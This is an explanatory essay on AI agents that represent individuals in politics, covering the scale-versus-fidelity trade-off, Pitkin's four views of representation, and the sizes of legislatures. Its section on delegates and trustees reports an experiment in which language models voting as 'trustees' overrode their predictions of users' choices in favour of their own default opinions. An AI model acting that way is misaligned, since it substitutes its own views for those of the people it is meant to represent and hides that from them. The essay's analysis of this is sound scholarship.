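# Scale and accuracy in political representation by AI agents

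## Why large groups need someone to speak for them

Political representation is the practice of speaking, voting or deciding on behalf of other people. In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined it as making people "present again" where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists seven components that almost every account of it includes. The last is what the representative leaves out, meaning the opinions, interests and perspectives that nobody voices. In the mid-2020s researchers began to build AI agents that learn one person's views and speak for that person, in the hope of leaving out less. The case for such agents starts from the old problem that a large group has no time to listen to all its members.

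Three hundred people who each speak for five minutes on one question need 25 hours. A million people need five million minutes, or about nine and a half years without a break. In general, *n* people who speak for *t* minutes each need *n* × *t* minutes. If everyone listens to every speech, the group spends a total of *n*² × *t* minutes, so a group ten times as large spends a hundred times as much time.

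The political scientist Robert Dahl made this kind of argument in *After the Revolution?* and returned to it in *On Democracy* (2015). He imagined a city-state of ten thousand citizens, a size some Greek theorists thought about right for self-government. If each citizen spoke for ten minutes, the assembly would sit for more than two hundred eight-hour days to settle a single matter. With half an hour each, it would sit for almost two years. Dahl added that meeting online removes the problem of distance but doesn't reduce the number of speakers.

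Dahl conceded that most people do not want to speak. He quoted a study of 1,129 town meetings held in small Vermont towns between 1970 and 1994. On average, 139 people attended, about a fifth of the eligible voters, and 45 of them spoke. The meetings lasted almost four hours, so each speaker had about five minutes in total. Such meetings are therefore more workable than the arithmetic suggests, but only because a few people do the talking. In Dahl's view, those few represent the rest in everything except the vote, and nothing ensures that they resemble the people who stay silent or stay at home.

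Elected representatives also have too little time to hear from everyone. A member of the US House of Representatives who spent eight hours every day meeting constituents, with ten minutes for each adult in the district, would need more than twenty years to meet them all. Dahl concluded from this that the more citizens a democratic unit has, the less each can participate directly in its decisions and the more they must delegate to others. He called this the law of time and numbers.

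### Three ways of saving attention

Large groups have found three main ways to economise on listening, and they often combine them.

One option is to elect a few people who attend full time. John Stuart Mill thought in 1861 that size alone made representative government the best form for any community larger than a single small town, because citizens there can take part in person in only a minor share of public business. Elections, however, lose detail about what voters want. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes parties and candidates as offering bundles of proposals. The bundling spares voters the work of judging each proposal, but a voter who likes one party's housing policy and another party's tax policy cannot express both preferences, and no mechanism guarantees that the bundles on offer fit everyone.

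Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has quantified the loss in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Three such answers can pick out one candidate among eight (2³ = 8), so a citizen who votes once in four years among eight candidates sends three bits. A referendum with five propositions adds five more. These are upper limits, because a predictable vote carries less information. The count also doesn't measure what votes can do. Three bits from each voter across a country can remove a government, but they give the next one very little information about what to do instead.

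Another way is to draw a random sample and listen only to the people in it. This works because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If a share *p* of the population holds some view, the standard error of an estimate from *n* randomly drawn people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a thousand people and an evenly split public, the estimate usually falls within about three percentage points of the true share, whether the population is a city or a continent.

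A sample can also be fairer than open participation. *The Citizen as Respondent* (Verba, 1996) argues that ordinary participation gives government a biased picture of the public because it takes time, money and skill, which people have in unequal amounts. Answering a survey requires very little of these, so Verba thought surveys came closest to an unbiased picture. This holds for an ideal survey, but real surveys miss the people who refuse to answer.

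People in a sample can deliberate as well as answer questions. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes We the People, a project in which the pollster Scott Rasmussen recruited about 2,500 Americans, five from each congressional district, for a national conversation. He says that he chose them at random while keeping the group representative by age, race, party and education. Citizens' assemblies do something similar in person, with weeks of discussion, but they are expensive and slow to convene. All such designs leave out the people who are not selected. Fewer than one American in a hundred thousand took part in We the People. Everyone else had, at best, someone like them taking part, and no way to object if that person said something they would not have said.

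The remaining way is to let everybody answer but limit what they can say. A ballot paper or a poll question turns a person's view into a tick that takes seconds to count. The tick leaves out the person's reasons, how strongly they hold the view, and any option the question's author did not think of. Elections are what The Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Power* calls "blunt instruments", because the result does not show why the winner won. Referendums narrow the choice to one proposal, but the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) that a popular idea can fail because its wording is slightly off, and that its supporters may then wait years for another chance. A legislature would have amended the wording and voted again.

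### Scale and fidelity

These methods save attention in different places, and comparing them takes two measures. One is *scale*, which is how many people a system covers and how many decisions it covers for each of them. Millions of people can vote in a national election, but each makes only a choice or two every few years. A Vermont town meeting covers a few hundred people at most, who settle one item after another. Gudiño-Rosero makes a similar division when he writes that democracies face trade-offs between the frequency, scope and means of participation.

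Citizens have limited time both to listen to one another and to read about the issues. Even if nobody had to listen to anybody else, each citizen would still have to do the reading. Schneier and Sanders imagine future ballots with hundreds of items. A voter who gave ten minutes to each of three hundred items would spend 50 hours on one ballot, and ten minutes is not long for a zoning rule or a pension formula. Online voting can easily include more people, but it doesn't reduce the time each of them needs to read about the issues.

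*Fidelity* is how accurately a representative speaks and votes for the person represented. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, write that representation has always traded scale against fidelity, and they think that delegating to AI agents eases this tradeoff. They reason that human attention sets the limit, and that an agent can attend to matters when its user cannot.

### Language models, agents and a planning dispute

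These agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text, one small piece at a time. The models learn through training rather than from rules that people write by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training algorithms adjust the strengths of the connections inside a model whenever it makes mistakes, until its output improves. Further training makes the model answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products of this kind.

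An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that can carry out a task in several steps with little human supervision. Besides replying when someone types, as a chatbot does, an agent can keep notes from earlier conversations, detect that a consultation has opened, read the documents, submit a comment and check the following week for changes.

Language models can play several roles in politics, and writers on the subject sometimes conflate them. Suppose a town council must decide whether to allow two hundred flats on the car park beside the railway station. One resident, a nurse who works nights, would accept the flats if the bus stop on the site stays. She cannot say so at the hearings, because they take place on Tuesday evenings, when she is at work. If the council held a referendum instead, she could not state her condition on the ballot paper.

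An AI mediator helps people who take part themselves. Suppose forty residents come to a hearing and type in their views. The mediator drafts a statement that most of them might accept, they criticise it, and the mediator writes another. An issue such as a bus stop gets into the statement only if one of them brings it up.

Mediators of this sort already work on a large scale. In February and March 2025, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed their area's future on Polis, a website where participants post short ideas and vote on one another's. Nearly 8,000 residents took part and cast more than a million votes, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). They posted 3,940 ideas, according to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw used a language-model tool to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and the tool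 did in minutes what would have taken a team days or weeks, as Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports.

This greatly reduced the planners' work but changed less for residents. A million votes among 8,000 people is about 125 each, so the average participant reacted to roughly 3 per cent of the ideas. About nine in ten residents of Bowling Green did not take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that mediators let a process absorb more input, but a human must still supply every contribution when the process needs it.

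**A citizen simulation** removes that requirement by predicting what people would say instead of asking them. The council's consultants describe each resident to a model in a line or two (the nurse is "woman, 34, rents, works at the hospital") and ask it how that person would respond to the flats. The model may well predict that a renter wants more homes, but it has no information about the bus stop. The nurse never learns that anyone simulated her.

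*Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, 2024) describes a very similar system, in which language-model agents play a planner and thousands of residents with different backgrounds. The planner agent drafts a land-use plan, some of the resident agents discuss it while the others listen, and the planner agent revises it in response. Such a system is attractive because consulting real residents takes time and experienced staff. Low and colleagues object to simulations because the people being imitated cannot see, approve or correct what the model produces, even where it affects their lives.

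**An AI representative** learns one person's views from that person and then speaks, ranks or votes for them when they are absent. The nurse spends twenty minutes answering her agent's questions about housing and transport, and the agent stores her answers in a *profile*. On Tuesday it tells the hearing that she accepts the flats if the bus stop stays. On Wednesday she can read what it submitted and change it. This arrangement differs from a simulation because she supplied the view and can correct it, and from mediation because she was absent from the hearing.

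Some commercial tools that look like AI representatives only help people speak for themselves. Objector, a British service described in eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*, charges £45 to write a planning objection grounded in policy, but the customer still has to notice the application and decide to object. Such services do show what happens to the recipients when objections become easy to write. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, says in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that councils are receiving more and more AI-written comments. Some are far too long, and some cite policies or court cases that do not exist.

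An agent saves time for the person it represents, but not for the people who have to listen. If a million agents each delivered a five-minute speech to a human audience, hearing them all would take nine and a half years. Agents can extend participation to very large groups only if software also does most of the listening and condenses the speeches into something people can read or count. A scheme that gives everyone a representative therefore requires delegating both to the agents and to whatever combines their positions.

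*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) accepts that face-to-face deliberation cannot reach whole populations, but argues that AI should help citizens express and understand one another's views, not speak on their behalf. Whether that caution is justified depends largely on how accurately the nurse's opinion reaches the council. Her agent knows about the bus stop because she mentioned it, but if the hearing turns to the height of the building, which she never discussed, the agent must guess or stay silent. The combining step may reduce her condition to a general remark about transport. She may never open Wednesday's report, and if she had attended the hearing, she might have heard something that changed her mind. Accuracy can be lost at each of these points, but elections, samples and ballots lose accuracy too. The question is therefore whether personal agents reduce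 the total loss or only move it to places where it is harder to see.

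## What it means to represent a person accurately

Whether an AI agent accurately represents a nurse at a council hearing depends on the standard. One standard is whether the agent said what she would have said. Another is whether the council reached the same decision it would have reached with her in the room. A third is whether the decision is good for her, whatever she thinks of it. A fourth is whether she knowingly authorized the agent and can revoke that authority. An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others, so a claim of high fidelity means little unless it specifies the standard.

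### Matching choices and matching outcomes

Most research tests whether the agent makes the choice the person would make. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually score models against people's expressed preferences, such as survey answers. It is easy to collect these preferences and count how often a model matches them.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that judging a representative by how closely it copies a person is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. It is too strict because many features of what a person says don't affect the result. If the council's drafting software ignores spelling and tone, the nurse's agent need not reproduce hers. It is too lenient because a small error can grow over several rounds. An agent might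 match nineteen of the nurse's twenty sentences but leave out the one about the bus stop. The first draft then omits the stop, nobody else defends it, and the final plan removes it. The second objection applies only to near copies, since a perfect copy would make no errors, but near copies are the most anyone can expect to build.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare results. Let π describe how the real participants behave, meaning what each would say, and with what probability, at every point in the process. Let π̃ describe the same group after agents have replaced some or all of its members. A mechanism τ, such as a vote or an AI mediator, turns what they say into an outcome ω, and a function Q scores that outcome for each participant. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

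R(π, π̃) = max over τ ∈ T and Q ∈ F of L( E[Q(ω) | π, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

L is the gap between how well each person does on average when the process is run many times with the real people and how well they do when it is run with the agents. The maximum is taken over the classes T and F, to find the mechanism and scoring function that make this gap largest. Jarrett and colleagues call R "representativity", although a lower value is better. Zero means that nobody can expect to do better or worse when agents replace the people. The agents may still produce a different decision, as long as each person values it as much as the one the real people would have produced.

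This was tested using records of 1,662 sessions in which groups of three to five people in the UK discussed a political question. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write the critiques and reran the revision with the models' critiques instead of the people's. According to a model that predicts how far each person would agree with a statement, agreement fell little or not at all, whether the trained agents replaced one participant or everyone. But they concede that endorsement by actual people is the firmest ground for calling an agent faithful.

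The experiment also exposed a weakness in the standard. When the researchers replaced only one person with an agent, a language model rated the final statement about equally close to the original whether the agent was good or poor. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If the nurse's input would not have changed the outcome of a process, any agent represents her perfectly by this standard. Taking the worst case over many mechanisms guards against this only if her input would have changed the outcome of at least one of them.

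Anthis and colleagues used a similar-looking measure of how closely a group's decision matches what the represented person wanted. Their agents divided a budget among four priorities, and the researchers compared the group's final budget with the one that the represented person (usually a simulated one) preferred. Similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. If someone wants to spend 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80. This score doesn't show whether she would have got as much in person, and an agent more stubborn than its user can raise it. Under Jarrett and colleagues' definition, an agent that wins her more than she would have won herself is also inaccurate.

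### Pitkin's four views

In political theory, Pitkin's 1967 book distinguishes four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with the test each implies. The formalistic view concerns how representatives came to hold their position (authorisation) and whether the people they represent can punish them or demand a response (accountability). It has no test of how well they do the job. On the descriptive view, a good representative resembles the people represented. On the symbolic view, a good representative is one whom those people accept as standing for them. On the substantive view, a good representative is one whose actions serve their interests.

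An agent that makes the choices the nurse would make is a descriptive representative, because it resembles her in opinions instead of looks or background. An agent that serves her interests meets the substantive standard. Matching outcomes is also a substantive standard, because Jarrett and colleagues score an outcome by its worth to the participants, though they measure that worth by each participant's own agreement. Her power to appoint and dismiss the agent is formalistic representation. Surveying users on whether they feel well represented measures symbolic representation, and people can feel well represented by an agent that misreports their views.

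Pitkin never fully explained how the four kinds of representation fit together, and she thought that some of them conflict. In her view, descriptive representation left no room for accountability. For example, the nurse could hardly hold an exact copy of herself to account for doing what she would have done.

It is less obvious what counts as authorising software than what counts as authorising a politician. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines authorisation through a mandate, a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. The person must create the record by an act of authorisation and be able to revoke it, and the agent's behaviour on their behalf must originate in it. A thermostat's setting is a mandate because whoever sets it gives the device a task and can change it at will. A setting that only adjusts a service whose goals come from its designer is not a mandate.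 By this definition, the nurse's twenty minutes of answers create a mandate if she gives them as instructions, but a profile that a company compiles from her browsing history does not, even if it predicts her well.

An agent she has authorised also has duties that have little to do with matching her opinions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents in bargaining, takes five from the law of agency: loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Some of these can conflict with reporting her views in full. Suppose the nurse would, if pressed, accept the flats even without the bus stop. An agent that volunteers this describes her accurately but weakens her bargaining position.

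The political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates two meanings of accountability: explaining what one did and why, and facing punishment for doing it badly. Elections combine the two. An AI agent holds no office it could lose, so a user who dismisses it protects herself but gives it no reason to behave better beforehand. Accountability for AI representatives therefore has to rely more on explanation.

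### Delegates and trustees

The substantive view leaves open who decides what is good for the person. A delegate follows people's stated wishes, while a trustee acts on a judgement of their interests. The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given when the city elected him to Parliament in 1774. He told the voters that their wishes ought to have great weight with him, but that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. He added that once Bristol had chosen him, he was a member of Parliament rather than the member for Bristol. If the city formed a hasty opinion against the good of everyone else, he should no more try to put it into effect than any other member should (closing passage, reprinted in *The Founders' Constitution*, University of Chicago Press).

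Burke acted on this view. According to an editor's note to the speech, he went against his constituents on several issues and angered them so much that he could not win in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Bristol's voters could stop a trustee whose judgement they disliked from representing them, but not from sitting in Parliament.

Pitkin thought that both sides of the argument were right about part of what representation means. The represented person must be absent, or nobody would need a representative, but must also in some sense act through the representative. She proposed that a representative should promote people's interests in a way that does not lead them to object to what is done in their name. Her formula doesn't settle whether the representative or the represented should give way when people object to what would serve their interests.

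The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued that the old debate between trustees and delegates combines three distinctions: whose good representatives pursue, whose judgement they rely on, and how much the prospect of sanctions influences them. A personal AI trustee would rely on its own judgement, as Burke did, but it would serve one user rather than the whole nation. Burke insisted that Parliament was not a "congress of ambassadors" from hostile interests, yet a million such agents would look very much like one.

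Fulay and colleagues tested language models in each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans with varied backgrounds. They then chose one group of policies on which experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water, and another group that is contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each voted on behalf of every imaginary person. Newer models have since replaced all four.

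As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, it did this for each of six five-year periods. The researchers multiplied each score by α^t, where *t* numbers the periods from 0 to 5 and α lies between 0 and 1, and added up the results for each option. The option with the higher total got the vote. A lower α gives later periods less weight. For example, an invented policy that hurts at first and helps later might score 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 for yes and 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35 for no. The trustee votes yes with α = 1, when the totals are 330 and 285, but no with α = 0.5, when they are about 77 and 109. Another version weighed one short-term score against one long-term score.

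The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion, without a voter to represent, and called this its default. The table shows the percentage of votes on contested policies that matched the default. The trustee here gives heavy weight to the long term.

| Contested policies | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
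| Republican voters | 19 | 62 |
| Independent voters | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic voters | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

When the models acted as trustees, they moved towards their own opinions, mostly away from the views of Republicans and people on low incomes. They overrode their own predictions of Republican voters' choices in at least four votes out of ten. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

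On the policies where experts agree, trustees moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and agreement with the experts among Republican voters rose from 68 to 87 per cent. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which a trustee may vote more wisely on settled questions but with more bias on open ones. But every model's default already matched the experts on the settled questions, so a shift towards the default would produce both results. The experiment therefore cannot show that the trustees weighed anyone's interests better. GPT-4o mini did not even move towards its default reliably. On tariffs, its agreement with its own default fell from 64 per cent as a delegate to 3 per cent as a trustee, and its answers depended on how the researchers phrased the policy.

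The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. But the experiment shows that the same model, given the same description of a person, can vote very differently depending on its instructions. A user who doesn't know which role her agent plays can't tell whether its vote is a prediction of how she would vote or a judgment about what is good for her.

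### One person and the whole group

So far the question has been whether one agent represents one person. A council that hears from thousands of agents may care more about the combined answer. Suppose it asks how tall the building should be and averages the answers. The nurse wants six storeys and her neighbour, a retired teacher, wants two. Neither has told their agent, and the agents guess three and five. The average is four storeys whether the people or their agents answer, although the nurse's agent asked for half the height she wanted and the teacher's asked for more than double.

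Individual fidelity is how accurately each person is represented, and collective fidelity is how accurate the combined result is. If *e*ᵢ is the error that person *i*'s agent makes, the average individual error is the mean of |*e*ᵢ|, here 3 storeys. The collective error is the absolute value of the mean of *e*ᵢ, here (−3 + 3)/2 = 0. The collective error cannot exceed the average individual error, so accurate agents guarantee an accurate average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they do here, so an accurate average is no evidence that the agents are accurate.

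Political scientists drew this distinction for legislatures decades ago. In *Collective vs. Dyadic Representation in Congress*, Weissberg (1978) observed that earlier studies had nearly always compared individual members of Congress with their own districts. He instead compared Congress as a whole with the American people as a whole, and concluded that citizens were probably better represented than the earlier approach suggested. The two kinds of representation can even move in opposite directions. *Representation* (2015), a chapter from Oxford Handbooks Online, describes Congress as most similar to the public in periods when its members responded least to their own districts.

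Collective fidelity is enough for some purposes. A government that wants to know only the average view may just need a random sample. An AI representative is also meant to represent the individual accurately, so the nurse has a complaint if the public record wrongly shows her asking for three storeys, even though the council's figure came out right. Low and colleagues worry instead that agents which misrepresent their users could distort the collective result while participation appears broad, and that the people affected may never notice.

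### When there is no settled preference to match

The nurse's agent had to guess about the height because she had never thought about it and so had made no choice for it to match. If someone had asked her outside the hospital, she might have named a figure, but a different one on another day, and an agent that reproduced it would be matching an answer she gave by chance. Pitkin's account is more permissive, requiring only that a person's wishes be "potentially there", so an agent may act where she has no view as long as she could form one and object. Mansbridge argues that people whose interests are still unformed do better with a representative who shares their experience, such as another night-shift worker. An AI agent has no such experience to draw on. It should abstain or ask her if it is a delegate, while as a trustee it can act, but the experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that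 its own default opinions would shape the result.

It is also hard to represent someone who has a view but would give it up on hearing the arguments. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people took part in budget discussions both in person and through an agent, and they changed their views more when they spoke for themselves. An agent that keeps to what the nurse said on Monday may therefore misstate what she would have thought by the end of Tuesday's hearing. The definition of Jarrett and colleagues can handle part of this, because it covers how people respond at each stage of a discussion, so a faithful agent concedes where its user would have conceded. But it treats the preferences used to score the outcome as fixed, so it allows for the nurse being persuaded to accept a different compromise but not for a change in what she wants.

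One response is for the agent to represent the view the nurse would reach under good conditions. Fulay and colleagues connect the trustee's role with "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI might follow the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to deliberate. But the better-informed nurse doesn't exist, so she cannot correct anyone's account of her. An agent can get some of the benefit with less risk by bringing the real nurse the arguments from the hearing and asking whether they change her mind.

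An agent can also cast the right vote for the wrong reason. In one of the sessions that Jarrett and colleagues used, a participant supported a mandatory tax on the wealthy but warned that a severe one would drive them and their money abroad. The larger trained model agreed with the tax and gave the same warning, but added that the gap would widen if people left. The participant's critique did not mention a gap. This addition would make no difference to a vote, but a mediator might take it as a reason to add a passage on inequality that the participant never asked for. How much an agent's reasons matter to its accuracy therefore depends on how the process uses them, and the same agent can represent someone faithfully in a referendum but not at a hearing.

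Most of the standards cannot be applied to young children and future generations. Someone not yet born has made no choices and cannot appoint or dismiss a representative. That leaves only their interests, which are hard to identify when nobody knows what their circumstances will be. The philosopher Wendy Salkin has described how people become informal representatives without authorisation because an audience treats them as speaking for a group. She would permit this only under demanding conditions, including that the group has authorised the representative or would do so. An agent that speaks for the residents of 2080 would be only a trustee. It could still argue usefully for their interests, but its accuracy would depend on its designers' view of what those residents will need, and the residents could not object. Children can at least reject what someone said for them once they grow up.

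### If representation shapes what people want

All these standards assume that a person's wishes or interests exist before anyone represents them. Constructivist political theorists deny this. Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) describes representation as a series of claims that a representative stands for a group, each including a picture of what the group is like and what it needs. Saward argues that a constituency's interests have to be "read in" more than "read off", and that the delegate and trustee roles both wrongly assume a fixed set of interests that the representative can know.

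Disch's *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* draws on research into how citizens learn, which found that political groups form and define their interests in response to messages and proposals from representatives. If so, agreement between a group and its representatives is weak evidence of who followed whom. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), Disch proposes a different measure of legitimacy. She calls it reflexivity, which is roughly how far a political system invites and considers objections from the people it represents.

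Neither author thinks that representatives have unlimited power to shape what people want. Saward gives the example of Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election and portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration. The result did not substantially support this portrayal. Audiences can reject a portrayal of themselves, which Saward calls "reading back", but he then needs to explain what they compare it with. Simon Thompson raises this problem in his commentary *Making representations*, asking what role is left for the real people behind a claim if the claim creates its own object.

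In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something, both of which are called representation. A lawyer represents her client before the court, and in her closing speech she also represents him *as* an innocent bystander. Portrayal involves a description as well as the two parties. The description can be new, and can even change the person, without having created that person. Fossen imagines a self-conscious king who sees a majestic painting of himself, gains confidence and becomes majestic.

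The nurse's agent both speaks for her at the hearing and portrays her in its profile as, say, a renter who puts transport first. She may read Wednesday's report, find the description flattering and come to think of herself that way. Her approval would then be poor evidence that the profile was accurate on Tuesday. Researchers measuring how well an agent matches its user therefore have to record the user's answer before the user sees the agent's.

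The constructivist argument narrows the idea of fidelity but does not eliminate it. If she never said that she would accept six storeys, a report that she did is still false. Beyond such facts, Fossen holds that the represented person comes first in the order of justification, even when she and her representative influence each other. A representative must be able to justify its actions by her interests, treat its own view of those interests as fallible and leave her room to dispute it. One that ignores her objections fails to represent her, even if its guesses are right. In *Making Representations*, Saward holds that acceptance by the appropriate constituency can confer democratic legitimacy, but only under certain conditions.

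Those conditions are harder for a personal agent to meet than for a politician. A politician makes claims about the public openly, where rivals, journalists and voters can dispute them. The nurse's profile is private, so she may be the only person who can notice that it describes her wrongly.

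## How much accuracy human institutions lose as they grow

AI representatives will make mistakes, but so do the legislatures, polls and assemblies they would supplement. When Americans debated ratifying their new Constitution in 1787 and 1788, they argued over whether such mistakes grow with the population.

The Constitution gave the first House of Representatives 65 members for a country of almost four million people. Its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, thought this far too few. One of them, who wrote in a New York newspaper as Brutus, argued that representatives should resemble the people who choose them, and that no 65 men could know the wants of so large a country. He came close to stating the trade-off between scale and accuracy in his first essay, where he argued that an assembly that shared the sentiments of a large population would have to be so numerous and unwieldy that it would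 suffer from the faults of direct democracy. He therefore wanted most power to stay with the states.

Melancton Smith told New York's ratifying convention in June 1788 that representatives should be "a true picture of the people", which meant including farmers of middling wealth. He doubted that a district of thirty or forty thousand people would unite behind such a farmer rather than a celebrated general or lawyer. He proposed one member for every 20,000 people until the House had 300.

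James Madison defended the larger republic in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays in favour of ratification. In the tenth essay he wrote that elected representatives could "refine and enlarge the public views". He argued that a large republic would offer voters more good candidates, and that its many competing interests would make it harder for a majority to combine against everyone else. He admitted that a representative with too many electors would know too little about local circumstances, but thought that one with too few would be too attached to them. In essay 55 he argued that even an assembly of philosophers becomes a mob if it is large enough, and in essay 58 that enlarging a chamber makes it look more democratic but leaves fewer people directing it.

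Both sides expected representatives of large districts to be less like their constituents, but they disagreed about whether this was a loss. Smith applied what Pitkin would later call the descriptive standard, and Madison applied the substantive one. But Madison's defence works only if representatives depart from their constituents' opinions knowingly and for good reasons, because a member who is mistaken about what voters think is not refining their views.

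### From 37,000 people per seat to 761,000

Madison predicted that the House would grow to 400 members within fifty years, but it grew more slowly. The census of 1790 counted 3.9 million people, including almost 700,000 enslaved people who had no vote. There were about 60,000 people for each of the 65 original seats, and when Congress raised the number of seats to 105 after the census, the average fell to about 37,000. Congress kept adding seats until the 1910s, but the population grew faster. According to Inside Science's *Math Could Help Set Right the Sizes of National Legislatures* (2021), a 1929 law held the House at 435, the number Congress had chosen after the 1910 census. There were 212,000 people per seat in 1910 and about 761,000 in 2020, twenty times as many as in the early 1790s.

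The U.S. Constitution allows at most one House member for every 30,000 people, which would now mean a House of about 11,000. The ACE Project, a reference work on elections, describes why countries keep their legislatures much smaller. Adding members makes it easier for constituents to reach a member, but it also multiplies the lines of communication among legislators, which makes lawmaking less effective.

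### The cube-root rule

The best-known attempt to balance these burdens is Rein Taagepera's *The Size of National Assemblies* (1972). Taagepera plotted the sizes of assemblies in the mid-1960s, from Gambia's 32 members to China's 3,040, against the populations of their countries. He found that the sizes were close to the cube root of the population, then looked for a reason.

Suppose that *P* people are politically active and *A* of them sit in the assembly. Call any link between two people who can talk to each other a channel. If every member can talk to every other, the assembly has *A*(*A* − 1)/2 channels. The average constituency has *P*/*A* active people, including the member, and needs *P*/*A* − 1 channels to connect the rest to the member. Taagepera supposed that members are most efficient when they divide their effort equally between the assembly and the constituency, and that every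 channel takes the same effort. The two numbers must then be equal:

*A*(*A* − 1)/2 = *P*/*A* − 1, and therefore *P* = *A*³/2 − *A*²/2 + *A*

An assembly of five, for example, suits 55 active people, with ten channels inside the assembly and ten in the average constituency. In assemblies of more than about twenty, the cubed term outweighs the others, so *A* is roughly the cube root of 2*P*. If half of the population *N* is politically active, then 2*P* = *N*, and the assembly should have about *N*^(1/3) members.

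For the 331 million people of the United States, the rule gives about 692 seats, or one for every 478,000 people. That is 257 more representatives than now, but each would still have almost thirteen times as many constituents as in the early 1790s. Constituencies get larger under the rule because, if seats grow as *N*^(1/3), the number of people per seat grows as *N*/*N*^(1/3) = *N*^(2/3). If a country's population grows a thousandfold, it gets ten times as many seats and a hundred times as many people per seat.

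Taagepera called his assumptions plausible but not self-evident, and said they did not amount to a proof. Some of his results look odd. When he worked backwards from actual assemblies to the share of people who must be politically active, he got 44 per cent for highly developed countries and 215 per cent for communist ones, which he put down to people filling several political roles at once. Even so, Inside Science reports that he relied on the rule when he recommended a parliament of about a hundred seats for newly independent Estonia, plus one to prevent ties.

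In *Size of National Assemblies*, the physicist Giorgio Margaritondo (2021) argues that the derivation contains a mistake. It sets the channels of one member's constituency equal to the channels of the entire assembly, although a single member is linked to only *A* − 1 colleagues. Counting channels per member on both sides gives a square root instead of a cube root. Taagepera had partly anticipated this by assuming that members also monitor their colleagues' discussions with one another, which he spelled out in a later version and Margaritondo finds unrealistic. Margaritondo also refitted Taagepera's data without fixing the exponent in advance and got 0.45 ± 0.03, closer to a square root than to a cube root.

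Auriol and Gary-Bobo (2012), in *On the optimal number of representatives*, also derive a square-root formula, using an economic model of representative democracy. They tested it on a hundred countries and judged the American legislature too small and the French and Italian ones too large. The formula makes the number of seats proportional to the square root of the population. The square root alone would give the United States a House of more than 18,000 members, so the formula needs a multiplier. Margaritondo considers this multiplier so difficult to estimate that he rejects all such formulas as guides to the best size. Even the small uncertainty in his fitted exponent changes the predicted size by about 40 per cent for a country of 617,000 people, and by more for a larger one.

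The dispute makes only a limited difference to fidelity, because even under a square-root rule the number of people per seat grows as *N*^(1/2). Constituencies stay the same size only if seats increase in proportion to the population. *How Many Representatives Do We Need?* (2022) recommends this, but only for the special case where a question has one correct answer, the assembly decides by majority vote, and society can identify the people most likely to be right. Brutus and Smith instead wanted legislators who resembled the public.

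### How well politicians know what people want

If representatives of large districts lose touch with their constituents, they should misjudge what those constituents think. Researchers can test this by asking politicians to estimate public support for a policy and comparing their estimates with survey results.

For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017), Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for US state legislatures in October 2014. About 1,800 replied, roughly a fifth of those contacted, and 685 of them already held office. They estimated what percentage of people in their district agreed with each of several policy statements, which came almost word for word from a national survey of 56,200 people. The table shows average support in these districts and the politicians' average estimate, in per cent.

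| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 |
| Abortion always a matter of choice | 55 | 46 |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 46 | 37 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38 | 50 |
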